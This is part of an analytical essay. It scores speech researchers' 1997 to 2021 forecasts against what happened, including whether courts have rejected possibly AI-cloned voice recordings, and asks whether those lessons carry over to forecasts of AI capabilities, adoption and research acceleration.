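| Ten-minute telephone chat without realising | 2050 | 2050 | 2050 | 2035 | 2030 | −20 |
| Voice control in cars is as common as power windows | 2007 | 2012 | 2020 | 2025 | 2030 | +23 |
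| Machines transcribe public proceedings | 2020 | 2020 | 2030 | 2030 | 2030 | +10 |
| A court throws out a voice recording | 2020 | 2020 | 2025 | 2035 | 2025 | +5 |
| Machines equal the average human transcriber | 2020 | 2030 | 2035 | 2030 | 2030 | +10 |

In 1997 the median respondent thought human parity in transcription was 23 years away, which put it at about 2020. The median wait was 27 years in 2003 and 26 in 2009, so over those 12 years the expected date moved back 15 years, to about 2035. The wait then fell to 15 years in 2015 and 9 in 2021, both of which put parity at about 2030.

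If a group's dates are right, the predicted wait should shrink by a year every year. Averaged over the ten statements, the wait was 17 years in 1997, 15 in 2003 and 16 in 2009, so it shrank by only one year over twelve years. After that the group mostly stopped pushing its dates back. The average date was 2025 in the 2009 survey, 2027 in 2015 and 2026 in 2021.

Survey respondents expected voice control in cars to be 10 years away in 1997, then 9, 11, 10 and 9 years away in later surveys. One respondent to the first survey had answered every statement with "in 10 years", adding that this answer had been valid 25 years earlier and would stay valid for another 25. For cars, later surveys have kept giving roughly that answer. Moore and Marxer report that respondents in 2015 still expected voice control in cars and automatic captions to arrive once machines could cope with overlapping speech and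 competing noise.

Speech researchers surveyed in 1997 predicted the date of human parity more accurately than those surveyed later, so a receding date does not prove that earlier forecasts were too optimistic. English transcription reached the level of the average transcriber in about 2022. The 1997 median was two years too early, the 2009 median was 13 years too late, and the 2021 median was still eight years too late. The share of respondents answering "never" to this statement rose from 9% in 1997 to 19% in 2003, which helped to push the median later. A slow decade seems to have convinced researchers that the problem was harder than they had thought, shortly before it became easier.

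### A provisional score

Moore and Marxer give no outcomes, but the 2021 medians can stand in for them, since by then respondents could see how most of the predictions were turning out. The medians for nine of the ten statements had moved later, by between 5 and 23 years, while the median for the ten-minute chat had moved 20 years earlier. Across all ten statements, the average shift was 12 years later.

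One entry behind this sum is doubtful. Moore and Marxer list the 1997 median for captions as 2010 but describe it as 3 years ahead instead of 13, so either the date should be 2000 or the distance is wrong. The distance seems more likely to be wrong. The 2005 paper gives the average 1997 answer as 2031 and the latest as 3001. If one of the roughly 75 respondents wrote 3001, leaving out that answer lowers the average to about 2018, which fits a median of 2010 much better than one of 2000. If the median was 2000 after all, captions slipped by 25 years and the average slip is 13.

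The same answer of 3001 misled Moore in 2005. He reported that the average forecast for automatic captions had dropped from thirty years away to fifteen, and took this for growing optimism. Most of the change disappears without that one answer.

The larger weakness of the provisional score is that respondents were not good judges of what had already happened. In 2021 their median date for dictation on most new PCs was 2020, 13 years too late. Using the 2021 medians therefore makes the 1997 respondents look less accurate than they were, at least on that statement. Scoring against real outcomes requires establishing what happened for each statement, which has not yet been done for the one about the courts.

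### Has a court thrown out a voice recording?

The statement concerns the first legal case in which a court rejects a voice recording because nobody can prove whether a person or a computer said the words. The technical part has come true. *AI-Generated Voice Evidence Poses Dangers in Court* (Wexler, Barrington and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 300 people listened to pairs of clips and judged whether both came from the same speaker. When the clips came from two real people who sounded alike, listeners mistook them for the same person about 10% of the time. When one clip was a real person and the other an AI copy of that person, they made this mistake about 80% of the time. Asked directly whether a clip was real or generated, listeners were right 64% of the time.

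The legal half has lagged because of the rules of evidence. In US federal courts, a party can usually get a recording admitted by calling a witness who knows the speaker and thinks the voice matches. The judge doesn't have to be convinced that the recording is genuine, because the jury decides that. Wexler and colleagues argue that a judge might have to admit a recording even after reliable forensic proof that it is fake, and they want to add the word "may" to the rule so that judges can refuse.

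Several defendants have argued that a recording of their voice could be fake. Audrey Mitchell, a law student, writes that in *USA v. Khalilian* the defence said a recording of threats could be a deepfake. The prosecution offered a witness who knew the voice, and the court replied, "That's probably enough to get it in." In Virginia, a man named Burnley had settled a dispute with his neighbours, and another party to the settlement accused him of breaking it by making calls under a false name. EDRM's *Evidence Sufficient to Demonstrate that Audio Recording Was Not a Deepfake* (2026) reports that he said the voice was somebody else's or an AI clone. The judge held a hearing and accepted the recording in March 2026 on evidence that included two sworn declarations, according to eDiscovery Today's *Audio Recording is Authentic, Rules Court, Rejecting Deepfake Claims* (2026).

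Iowa's Supreme Court took the same position on video. The defendant's lawyer pointed to well-known deepfakes but had no evidence that anyone had altered this video (Brown, 2026, *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed*).

Other cases come close but don't fit. An Indian court rejected a voice recording in June 2026 because there was no certificate or authenticated voice sample, with no suggestion that the speech was synthetic (Vaishya, *Voice Recording Of Bribe Demand Inadmissible Without S.65B Evidence Act Certificate*, 2026). A California judge dismissed a housing case over a deepfake video, but she could tell that it was fake (OECD, *AI Deepfake Evidence Submitted in California Court Leads to Case Dismissal*, 2025). In Puerto Rico, forensic experts concluded that AI had generated or altered a voice in a recording that a court had sent them, but *When Voices Lie*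 (Fernández and Flores Báez) mentions no ruling. Delhi's High Court sent a disputed phone recording for forensic tests in September 2026 (Thapliyal, *AI-Generated Voice Claim*, 2026).

Only one reported ruling fits the statement. The Criterion AI, a firm that sells expert-witness services, writes that in January 2026 a family court judge in Harris County, Texas, excluded a recording of a father's alleged threats. An expert had testified that a voice-cloning tool made it, and the judge found that the other side had not shown it was genuine. This is weak evidence because the firm gives no case name and has an interest in the story.

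The statement therefore came true in January 2026 on a lenient reading, but strictly it hasn't happened yet. Nobody can prove that it hasn't, because a "first case" could have gone unreported in any family court. The 1997 respondents may also have expected courts to ask for more proof than they do. If a witness who recognises the voice is enough, a recording can go to the jury even when it is impossible to verify.

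### Scoring the 1997 dates against what happened

The lenient reading below uses the most generous sensible meaning of each statement, and the strict reading uses a demanding one. Most of the verdicts follow from evidence already given. The statement about public proceedings counts as fulfilled on the lenient reading because Japan's parliament has drafted its records by machine since 2011. On the strict reading, most courts and parliaments would have to do the same without human editors.

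The statement about telephone lines is the hardest to settle. Moore's timeline cites a 2012 survey in which only 18% of contact centres with automated menus combined them with speech recognition. The 2002 date forecast in 1997 was clearly wrong, but no later count shows when, or whether, the share passed half. The lenient column resolves this uncertainty in the statement's favour. Where an arrival date is unknown, the table uses 2026 as a limit.

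| Statement, shortened | 1997 median | Lenient: true | Years late | Strict: true | Years late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictation on PCs | 2000 | 2007 | 7 | 2007 | 7 |
| Telephone lines | 2002 | By 2026 | Up to 24 | Not yet | 24 or more |
| TV captions | 2010 | By 2026 | Up to 16 | Not yet | 16 or more |
| Voice recognition at home | 2007 | 2018 | 11 | 2018 | 11 |
| Booking flights | 2007 | Not yet | 19 or more | Not yet | 19 or more |
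| Ten-minute chat | 2050 | By 2026 | At least 24 early | Not yet | Not due |
| Voice control in cars | 2007 | By 2026 | Up to 19 | Not yet | 19 or more |
| Public proceedings | 2020 | 2011 | 9 early | Not yet | 6 or more |
| Recording in court | 2020 | 2026 | 6 | Not yet | 6 or more |
| Human transcriber | 2020 | 2022 | 2 | Not yet | 6 or more |

On the lenient reading, the late statements were late by a total of 104 years and the early ones early by 33, a net of 71 years, so the 1997 respondents were about 7 years too early on average. On the strict reading, their forecasts for the nine statements that are due were too early by at least 114 years in total, or 12.7 years on average. Much of the gap between the two averages comes from the ten-minute chat, which the strict sum leaves out. Without it, the lenient average is 10.6 years.

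The lenient average mixes upper and lower limits, so its exact value means little, but the direction of the error is clearer. On the lenient reading, seven or eight of the ten events came later than the 1997 median, depending on whether one dates human parity to 2016, when Microsoft first claimed it, or to 2022.

### Did half the statements come true by their median dates?

The next table counts how many of the developments in the first three surveys arrived by their deadlines. If the group were well calibrated, about half would have. Telephone lines, captions and cars have no known arrival dates. They count as misses because respondents to later surveys still placed all three in the future when the earlier deadlines had passed or were about to.

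| Survey | Lenient reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 9 |
| 2003 | 4 of 10 | 1 of 8 |
| 2009 | 5 of 10 | 2 of 7 |

Judged leniently, the 1997 respondents were right about two items, public proceedings and the ten-minute chat. Those in 2003 were also right about dictation and human parity, and those in 2009 were right about all four and voice recognition at home. The 2009 respondents, who gave the most "never" answers and the latest dates, were therefore the best calibrated. Their score is slightly generous, though, because dictation had been on most new PCs since 2007, so they were not forecasting it.

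The strict column is also biased, because it counts only statements whose dates have passed. On this reading, statements with distant dates, such as the ten-minute chat, are still open. Any that come true before their median dates will count as successes, but until then only the misses are visible.

A score of 2 out of 10 is less surprising than it would be if the statements were independent. Six of them are about ordinary people or companies using speech recognition every day, and all six depended on recognisers that worked in noise and on people who wanted to talk to machines. Anyone who was wrong about those two things would miss most of the six. If the statements were independent and each had a 50% chance of success, two or fewer out of ten would succeed about 5% of the time, and none out of nine only 0.2% of the time. If the ten statements are worth about four independent ones, all of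 them would fail by chance one time in sixteen.

Ambiguous wording weakens the sample further, because the lenient and strict readings disagree on seven of the ten statements. They agree only on dictation on PCs, voice recognition at home and airline booking. With so few clear answers, the sample can show that the 1997 dates tended to be too early, but it can't measure calibration to within even twenty percentage points.

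A simpler sign of overconfidence is that the researchers agreed most closely on some of the dates they got most wrong. In 1997 their answers for telephone lines ranged from 1998 to 2020, with an average of 2003 and a standard deviation of only four years. In 2012, fewer than one in five contact centres with automated menus had speech recognition on them. Answers for dictation on PCs ranged from 1997 to 2010, with a standard deviation of three years, and nobody said "never". It happened in 2007, near the end of that range. Answers for the ten-minute chat varied far more, from 1998 to 4001.

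### Everyday uses and distant capabilities

The six statements about everyday use had median forecast dates between 2000 and 2010, and on the lenient reading they were about 16 years late on average. The two that are plainly about capability had later median dates. Human transcription was two years late, and the ten-minute chat came at least 24 years early. Public proceedings and the courtroom recording, which mix use and capability, were 9 years early and 6 years late, respectively.

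Part of this pattern would appear even if the group had no bias. An event forecast for three years ahead can happen at most three years early, but it can be any number of years late. An event forecast for 2050 can't be late yet. So nearby dates tend to look optimistic and distant dates pessimistic, whatever the statements are about.

The statements added later help show whether accuracy depended on how far away the predicted date was or on what was being predicted. Respondents in 2003 expected translating telephones in 27 years, and those in 2009 expected speech to become the main way to search on a mobile phone in 16 years. Both dates were distant, but translating telephones came early, while speech did not become the main way to search by the predicted date. This supports the idea that the researchers misjudged what people would do more than what machines could do, but two statements are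 weak evidence.

The researchers did distinguish between whether speech technology would be available and whether people would use it. In the 1997 discussion, many people firmly believed that most PCs would come with dictation, and then speculated about how few owners would use it. They also thought that telephone lines would switch to speech because companies wanted to cut costs, and that callers might get no choice. Callers seem to have resisted. In a 2009 study that Moore lists in his timeline, 40% of respondents said they avoided speech systems "whenever possible", and 42% said they used the internet instead of the phone. The researchers missed that companies could cut the cost of calls by moving customers to websites.

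### Round years

People prefer to answer in round numbers. Moore and Marxer found a peak at 2050 in all four surveys up to 2015. In 2021, five of the ten median dates were exactly 2030.

Some of this rounding is to a round number of years ahead rather than a round calendar year. Three of the 1997 medians are 2007, which was ten years away. Moore saw the same habit in the full set of answers, which peaked about ten years ahead in both 1997 and 2003, and he credits the speech researcher Ken Church with pointing it out. Moore wrote that there was strong evidence of putting most hard challenges "a fixed distance into the future".

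Rounding can hide small changes of opinion or make them look large. The median forecast for human parity moved from 2020 to 2030 between the first two surveys, but the same jump could have occurred if the group's typical view had moved only from 2024 to 2026. Rounding also makes the latest survey hard to interpret. In 2021, 2030 was both the next round year and roughly "ten years from now", so a respondent with no real opinion about cars or courtrooms might have written it for either reason.

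### Did experience help?

In 2009, the year with the most respondents, Moore also compared people's answers with how long they had worked in the field. He found no correlation between experience and optimism or pessimism, so that year's results contradict the familiar picture of hopeful newcomers and disillusioned veterans.

The surveys can't show whether experience made people more accurate. A veteran and a student might give the same average date even if one of them ordered the ten events much more accurately. To find out, Moore would have needed to link each person's answers to outcomes years later, but most respondents were anonymous.

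The result suggests that averaging forecasts from more researchers would not have removed the error. If long and short careers lead to the same expectations, those expectations probably come from something everyone at the workshop shares, such as benchmark results, demonstrations and corridor conversations. Averaging cancels errors that point in different directions, but it would not remove an error shared by all 81 people.

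### Who answered in 2021?

Moore and Marxer read the 2021 answers as a dramatic increase in optimism. Hardly anyone said "never", and 62% of respondents gave their names, which Moore and Marxer take as a sign of care. But only 21 of ASRU's many online attendees replied that year, despite the organisers' efforts. Each respondent therefore accounts for about 5 percentage points on a question, and the 2% share of "never" answers is six out of about 250.

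The median dates are imprecise for the same reason. When the 21 answers are sorted by date, we can say with roughly 97% confidence only that the wider group's median lies between the sixth and the sixteenth. That is a wide range for a question on which people's dates differ by decades.

Chance alone can't explain the lack of "never" answers, however. The share of respondents who answered "never" for booking flights fell from 41% in 2015 to one out of 21. If 41% of the field had still held that view, a random sample of 21 would include at most one of them about once in 4,000 tries. The people who replied may have been unusually keen on speech technology. Researchers may instead have changed their minds because voice assistants had improved a good deal, but that seems less likely because websites still suited the task better.

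Responses to the joke about keyboards suggest the same thing. The share who thought that hoarse workers would never turn to keyboards fell from 76% in 2015 to 10% in 2021, when the median date was 2070. It is hard to name a development in those years that would justify this change. Either the 2021 respondents were reluctant to call anything impossible, or they were not answering seriously.

Moore and Marxer note that if the 2021 medians are right, about 40% of the thirty statements should have come true by the next survey, due in 2027. Eleven statements have medians of 2026 or earlier, including all mobile devices having built-in speech recognition and phones controlling home appliances by voice. The group didn't expect quite 40%, though, because each median is only the year by which half the respondents thought an event would have happened. Some of the eleven should still not have come true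 by 2027, and some of the other nineteen should have come true early.

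## Do the lessons from speech hold for AI forecasts in general?

Speech researchers surveyed in 1997 predicted dates that were too early for most of the products on the survey's list. In 2009, speech researchers' median date for human-level transcription was 13 years too late. We can't tell from one field whether other forecasters make the same mistakes, but several people have scored forecasts about AI as a whole.

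### Are experts too optimistic?

Some of the founders of AI were certainly too optimistic. Muehlhauser quotes several guesses by the mathematician I. J. Good. In 1959 Good thought a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which put it between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he expected machines to set off an explosion in science in 1978. In 1970 he expected a machine cleverer than any person in about 1994, give or take ten years. These are slightly different events, but the predicted wait grew from 16 years in 1962 to 24 in 1970.

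Muehlhauser found that after about 1973 few experts still discussed human-level machines as a medium-term prospect. The excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that copy a specialist's decisions on one narrow subject. A collection of published forecasts he examined has only three from individuals between 1971 and 1992, all of them extrapolations of computer power. The collection is a poor sample, though, because 18 of its 65 forecasts came from a tight-knit circle of 1990s futurists and 23 from one man's interviews in 2011 and 2012.

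Surveys give a less dramatic picture. In the 1972 survey of computer scientists, 59% expected machines to reach adult-level intelligence within 50 years. Machines had not done so by 2022, so the majority was too optimistic, but the other 41% or so were not.

In 2023, Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* graded the median dates that machine learning researchers had given in AI Impacts' 2016 survey, and found that six milestones came later than expected and six came earlier. AI Impacts repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, and all nine milestones that had happened by 2023 came earlier than their median dates. For eight of the nine, the experts had given less than a 10% chance of success so early. ChatGPT met five of them three months after the survey, though the median forecasts for those five had been between four and ten years. Respondents also expected a machine good enough to win the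 World Series of Poker in 2027, although one had already beaten a former champion in 2019.

More recent forecasts have also mostly underestimated progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with results. The public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months.

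A review by the research group Epoch AI covers a survey in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. The table combines some of its results with Todd's and with those of an expert panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute.

| What they forecast | Forecasters | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard maths problems (FrontierMath), end of 2025 | Epoch AI's 421 | 40% | 40.7% |
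| Professional hacking contests (Cybench), end of 2025 | Epoch AI's 421 | 62% | 82% |
| Fixing real software faults (SWE-Bench Verified), end of 2025 | Epoch AI's 421 | 88% | 80.9% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September |
| Competitive programming (LiveCodeBench Pro), end of 2026 | Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | Panel of AI experts | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May |

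The last forecast was nearly out of date before the survey closed. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the panel answered between 20 April and 11 May, starting from a record of 1.5 hours. On 8 May the evaluation group METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes.

The 421 forecasters did well partly because they were unusual. Epoch AI describes them as mostly junior AI professionals, half of whom expected machines to beat human workers at every task by 2030. They predicted a FrontierMath score of 40% by the end of 2025. Todd, who made his forecast in August 2025 and was more bullish than most of the expert panel, predicted 32% by the end of 2026. But expecting fast progress could also lead forecasters to overestimate it. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI automates its own research within about two years. *Grading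 AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that real progress on the scenario's measurable predictions was about 65% of the predicted pace, which Lifland and Kokotajlo later revised to about 75%.

Todd's results are less independent than a list of misses suggests, because they all come from one 18-month period. He writes that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether a recent acceleration would last, and that his own forecasts often fell halfway between the faster and slower trends. The faster trend continued, which explains most of the misses, much as a few shared assumptions explained most of the late dates in the 1997 speech survey. Todd also has a stake in the results he is judging, because he had argued publicly that AI might match people by 2030 and had been accused of repeating company hype.

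Experts have therefore been too optimistic in some periods and not in others. In both fields, forecasters have tended to expect the recent pace to continue. The speech researchers surveyed in 1997 answered in the year that dictation software reached the shops, and those surveyed in 2009 answered after years of flat results. The AI researchers surveyed in 2022 answered just before ChatGPT was released. Anyone correcting for expert bias would need to know whether progress is about to speed up or slow down, which is what they are trying to forecast.

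### Do experts at least get the order right?

A forecaster might misjudge the pace of progress and still know which tasks are easier. The experts in the 2016 survey seem to have known which were easier. Levermore gave them a Brier score of 0.21 for 32 milestones, and a worse 0.31 when he randomly reassigned their forecasts to different milestones. They had also expected about nine of the milestones to happen by February 2023, and he judged that ten had. Lengthening or shortening all their predicted waits by a factor of 1.5 would have worsened the score to about 0.27 or 0.29.

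But Levermore shuffled the forecasts only once. His method rounded every forecast to 10%, 50% or 90%, so it is easy to work out the average over all possible shuffles. With ten of the 32 milestones true, the expected squared error is

- (10/32) × 0.81 + (22/32) × 0.01 = 0.26 for each of the 24 forecasts of 10%,
- 0.25 for each of the seven forecasts of 50%,
- (10/32) × 0.01 + (22/32) × 0.81 = 0.56 for the one forecast of 90%.

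The average is 0.27. The experts' ordering was therefore worth only a little over half of what the single shuffle suggested.

The counts are small too. The experts gave eight milestones at least an even chance of happening by early 2023, and four did. The four that didn't were folding laundry, beating the best players at StarCraft and Angry Birds, and learning Atari games in 20 minutes. The experts gave the other 24 milestones a lower chance, and six of those happened, most of them involving language or code. If the milestones had been ranked at random, the top eight would have included four or more of the ten that happened about one time in five.

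Later evidence is worse for the experts. Alexander reports a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which the 2022 respondents expected milestones to be reached and the actual order. Respondents to the 2016 survey expected proving theorems worthy of top mathematics journals to come last, with a median date of 2066. According to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026, so this milestone came about 40 years early. He adds that AI seems to have solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in September 2026. As late as December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem of that kind. Todd himself had put the chance of it happening by the end of 2027 at 7%.

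The speech surveys contain a similar reversal. In 1997 the median respondent expected voice to become the normal way to book flights 13 years before machines matched the average transcriber. Machines matched the average transcriber in about 2022, but voice booking never became the norm. Experts seem better at predicting the order in which similar tasks will be solved than the order of dissimilar ones, though nobody has tested this directly. The 1997 respondents correctly expected dictation to arrive before human-level transcription, which depends on the same technology.

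*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) provides another test, using 69 resolved questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. Forecasters had no overall bias, but only because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. They underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators, such as technology companies' share prices, though that could be chance. About 70% of the forecasts beat a guess that treated every value in the allowed range as equally likely. Such a guess is easy to beat, and forecasts on the site's other questions did much better.

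### Does ability run ahead of use?

Prieto's pattern resembles what happened with speech, where machines met several technical targets long before people changed their habits. He was cautious about the pattern. Some of the measures had little to do with AI, since the computing questions were mostly about supercomputers for scientific simulation. Most of the questions also closed before ChatGPT's release or soon after it.

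In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, the computer scientists Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of its effects will depend on how fast people and organisations change. Their example is medicine, where AI may well find promising drugs faster, but clinical trials will still take years because of regulation and the need to establish safety. Finding drugs faster then mostly lengthens the queue for trials, unless regulators and companies also find quicker ways to test them.

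Their second argument concerns what forecasters measure. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They asked expert reviewers to judge research papers written by AI agents, and the reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. Most benchmarks consist of checkable tasks, so a forecast that infers usefulness from benchmark scores doesn't measure this gap. Word error rate had the same weakness in speech.

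There are nevertheless good reasons to think that AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks, will spread faster than speech recognition did. To use speech recognition, people had to replace typing, which already worked, and talk aloud near colleagues. An agent accepts typed instructions and works inside software its user already has. The closest precedent in speech is automatic meeting notes.

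Several forecasts of AI adoption were too low, whereas comparable forecasts for speech were usually too high. The 421 forecasters expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Most forecasters expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%.

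Other measures have moved less. The 421 expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. Most forecasters predicted that large effects on employment and economic output would not appear by October 2026, and Todd agrees that they had not. Revenue may also overstate how widely people use AI, because a small number of heavy users can account for much of it.

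For AI, it helps to separate what systems can do, how much people use and pay for them, and how much work and the economy change as a result. Use and spending have recently kept up with capabilities much better than they did in speech. The evidence that changes in work and the economy lag is stronger, but it covers only a few years, and it would look the same so far if those changes took a decade to appear.

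### Is speech a fair comparison?

Speech recognition is one narrow field, and it might be unusual. Its history includes one plateau and one big change of method, too few to show how often either occurs. But a narrow field also has advantages, because researchers measured the same thing for decades and Moore put the same twelve statements to them five times, whereas most AI benchmarks last only a few years before systems approach a perfect score. Speech also became part of general AI when deep networks and then transformers took over both, so the later part of its record covers the same technology as the rest of AI.

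Speech research depended on a few funders, which is a more serious objection to applying its lessons to AI. DARPA chose the tasks and ended programmes, and part of the plateau of the 2000s reflects its decision to stop testing telephone speech. Progress in AI now depends on competing companies with their own revenue. But those companies are also few, buy similar hardware, and all need investors, who could lose patience together. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect the growth of training compute and research staff to slow, which would slow progress, before counting any help from AI itself. A forecaster in 2002 could usefully have asked what would happen to telephone error rates if DARPA lost interest, and would have had an answer by 2009.

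Speech research also received far smaller inputs than AI does now. ARPA's 1971 programme cost $15 million over five years. At their July 2026 rate, OpenAI and Anthropic together take in that much roughly every 80 minutes, ignoring inflation. The timing of progress in speech therefore shouldn't be used to date progress in AI, and a rule such as "about ten years late" has no basis outside speech. The forecasting method that worked best for speech carries over more easily. In 2009 the best guide to later accuracy was the growth of training data, and the difference in inputs is a reason to track them in AI too.

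The hardest objection to answer is that AI now speeds up AI research, whereas speech recognisers never sped up speech research. In November 2026, METR estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought AI's help with the research probably caused most of the speed-up. If each generation of models shortens the work on the next, any forecast that extends a past rate will underestimate progress, and the error will grow the further ahead the forecast goes.

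Kapoor and colleagues reply that the measured gains are on tasks with checkable answers, and that agents could not yet do open-ended research in their first tests. This limits the argument but doesn't defeat it, because much AI research is checkable. In 1977 Reddy blamed slow progress on having to build a whole system to test each combination of design choices, and AI agents that write code are well suited to building such systems. They would have done much less to speed up other parts of speech research, such as collecting recordings of people talking in noisy rooms. The history of speech research therefore helps little in judging how large the feedback will be, though it suggests that the slowest remaining step will limit it.

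### What a forecaster should change

Question wording deserves more care than most surveys have given it. In a 2019 survey reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), researchers predicted waits 57% shorter when asked for the year by which an event would reach a given probability than when asked how probable it was by a given year. In the 2016 survey, the median date by which machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2061, but the median for every occupation was 2138. The method of combining responses also affects the forecast, and Zhang and colleagues got 2058 instead of 2061 when they combined the 2016 responses about tasks differently. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) examines the judgement calls involved in fitting a curve to each person's answers and then merging the curves.

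Asking forecasters both for a date and for the probability by a fixed date at least exposes inconsistent answers. Levermore gives the example of writing a top-forty song. Respondents gave this milestone an even chance within ten years when asked for a date, but a 27.5% chance when asked about ten years directly. A forecaster who gives both answers has not yet formed a view. It also helps to ask first whether the event has already happened, which would have caught the poker answer in 2022 and the dictation answer in the 2009 speech survey.

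The Forecasting Research Institute wrote a test into its question by asking panel members when more than half of them would agree that artificial general intelligence exists, under a stated definition. They gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100 and, if it does, a median date of 2050. Summarizing this as "experts expect it by 2050" would leave out the condition that it happens before 2100. Combining the two answers, the overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.5 / 0.8), somewhere between 2050 and 2065.

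Forecasts should give separate dates for when an AI system will be able to do a task and when it will be widely used, and explain the gap between them. For a voice agent in a bank, the first date could be when it completes as many real calls as staff do, and the second when it handles half of the bank's calls. The second date depends on regulators, costs and customers who prefer an app. With separate dates, forecasters can see whether they were wrong about ability, use or both.

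Forecasts are also more useful when they state their inputs. The $16 billion revenue forecast was 3.4 times the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion. That figure was out of date, and the correct one at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Multiplying this by 3.4 gives $22 billion, so the old starting figure explains about 40% of the miss and underestimated growth explains the rest. Forecasters who wrote only "$16 billion" could not have separated the two errors. Todd makes a related point about benchmarks. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% predicts a later rise from 10% to 20% over the same length of time, which looks like a sudden jump to anyone counting percentage points.

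Most forecasters need wider ranges, especially when a method may be about to change. When Metaculus users were too bullish, the result fell below their 10th percentile more often than between their 10th percentile and their median. If their ranges had been right, it would have fallen between the two four times as often as below both. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, warned in 1963 that forecasters extend past trends and miss the "great and sudden mutations in scientific evolution".

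Separate scenarios, each with its own probability, capture such a change better than a range widened evenly around one central date. A forecaster in 2009 could have predicted an error rate for telephone speech in 2020 of about 17% if HMM systems stayed flat and about 5.5% if the long-run decline resumed, with a probability for each. A midpoint of 11% would have described neither future, just as Todd's halfway forecasts described neither in 2025. The ranges still have to rule out some outcomes. John McCarthy, another founder of AI, said in 1977 that the breakthroughs he wanted would take "five to 500 years", which was safe but didn't help anyone decide what to fund.
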